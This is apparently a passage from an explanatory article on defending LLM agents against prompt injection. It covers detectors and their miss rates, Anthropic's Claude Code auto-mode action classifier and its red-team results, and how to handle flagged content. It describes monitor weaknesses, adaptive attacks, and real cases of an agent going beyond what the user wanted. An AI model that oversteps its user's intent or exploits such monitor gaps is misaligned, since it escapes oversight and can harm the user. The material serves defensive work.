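To check a payment through a second channel, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file before paying a new or changed account. The attacker doesn't control that number, so a better-written email doesn't help. The check fails if the employee uses a number from the message, if the attacker has already changed the number on file, or if a manager waives the check for an urgent payment. Each call takes time, so companies often limit the checks to changed details and large sums.

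Sender authentication also doesn't depend on an email's wording, but it stops only forged addresses. A domain's owner can ask other mail servers to reject messages that fail authentication. Some genuine mail also fails, especially after a mailing list forwards it.

### Do detectors count as security?

Willison calls catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers search for the other 1%. A defence against SQL injection that failed once in a hundred attempts would be unacceptable. The adaptive attacks described earlier support his argument.

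Defenders of detectors reply that strict designs rule out many useful tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a team from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a landlord's email asks, a planner that can't read the email can't write the plan, because the steps are in the email. Developers can add a detector to such an agent without redesigning it.

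Detectors can also check actions instead of text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier from the experiment with paid testers. It receives the user's messages and the agent's planned tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an injection in those can't reach it directly. In earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes systems.

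In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, testers made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The testers had also developed the attacks on an older model and didn't revise them for these three.

Detectors also provide information about attacks. David C, who gives priority to limiting damage, still recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so repeated failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

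How much a detector helps depends on the attacker, but the agent needs limits either way. Suppose 1,000 copied injections reach an agent in a year and 20 of them would work. A detector that stops two thirds of those 20, as BrowseSafe-Guard did with unrevised injections, leaves about seven. Those seven would cause bad summaries if the agent can only write summaries, but thefts from the company if it can transfer money. The detector is worth using in both cases, but only limits on what the agent can do make the remaining seven tolerable. Against one attacker who can try 64 times, the same detector would make little difference, and the limits would matter even more.

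### What to do with a flagged item

A team also has to decide what happens after a detector flags something. When attacks are rare, most flagged items are harmless, so users have to be able to tolerate the response to a false alarm.

| Response | What happens | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | The agent never receives the item | The task doesn't depend on the item | The task may fail |
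| Strip | Software removes the suspicious passage and passes on the rest | The injection is hidden or clearly separate | Part of the injection may remain, or useful text may disappear |
| Quarantine | An analyst or a model without tools reads the item first | The item may be important | The user waits, or gets a false summary |
| Ask | The user sees the passage, its source and the planned action | The action is rare and has serious consequences | The user may approve without reading |

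Dropping flagged content is the simplest response, but it lets outsiders suppress information. Someone who posts an obvious injection in a comment on a competitor's page could make agents discard the whole page. He et al. point out that the agent needs to ignore the injection and still use the genuine data around it.

Stripping means removing instructions from untrusted text while keeping what the task needs. Peters-Gill and colleagues mention DataFilter, a separate model that does this. It has to find exactly where the injection starts and ends, which is harder than flagging the item, and an attacker can adapt to it as to any other detector.

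Claude Code uses milder responses. When its probe flags a web page or file, the agent still receives the content, along with a warning to treat it with suspicion. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

The 0.4% false-positive rate shows why a single block shouldn't end the work. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one false block is

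1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

if the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail for no reason.

When an email is flagged, software could restrict what the email agent can do instead of hiding the message. The agent would finish reading and summarising, but the software would disable sending until the user started a new session. If the flag was a false alarm, the user would lose only an automatic reply. If the injection was real, it could not make the agent send anything during that session. The software should also keep a copy of the flagged message and log any later tool calls, so that an analyst can look for the same sender or wording in other mailboxes.
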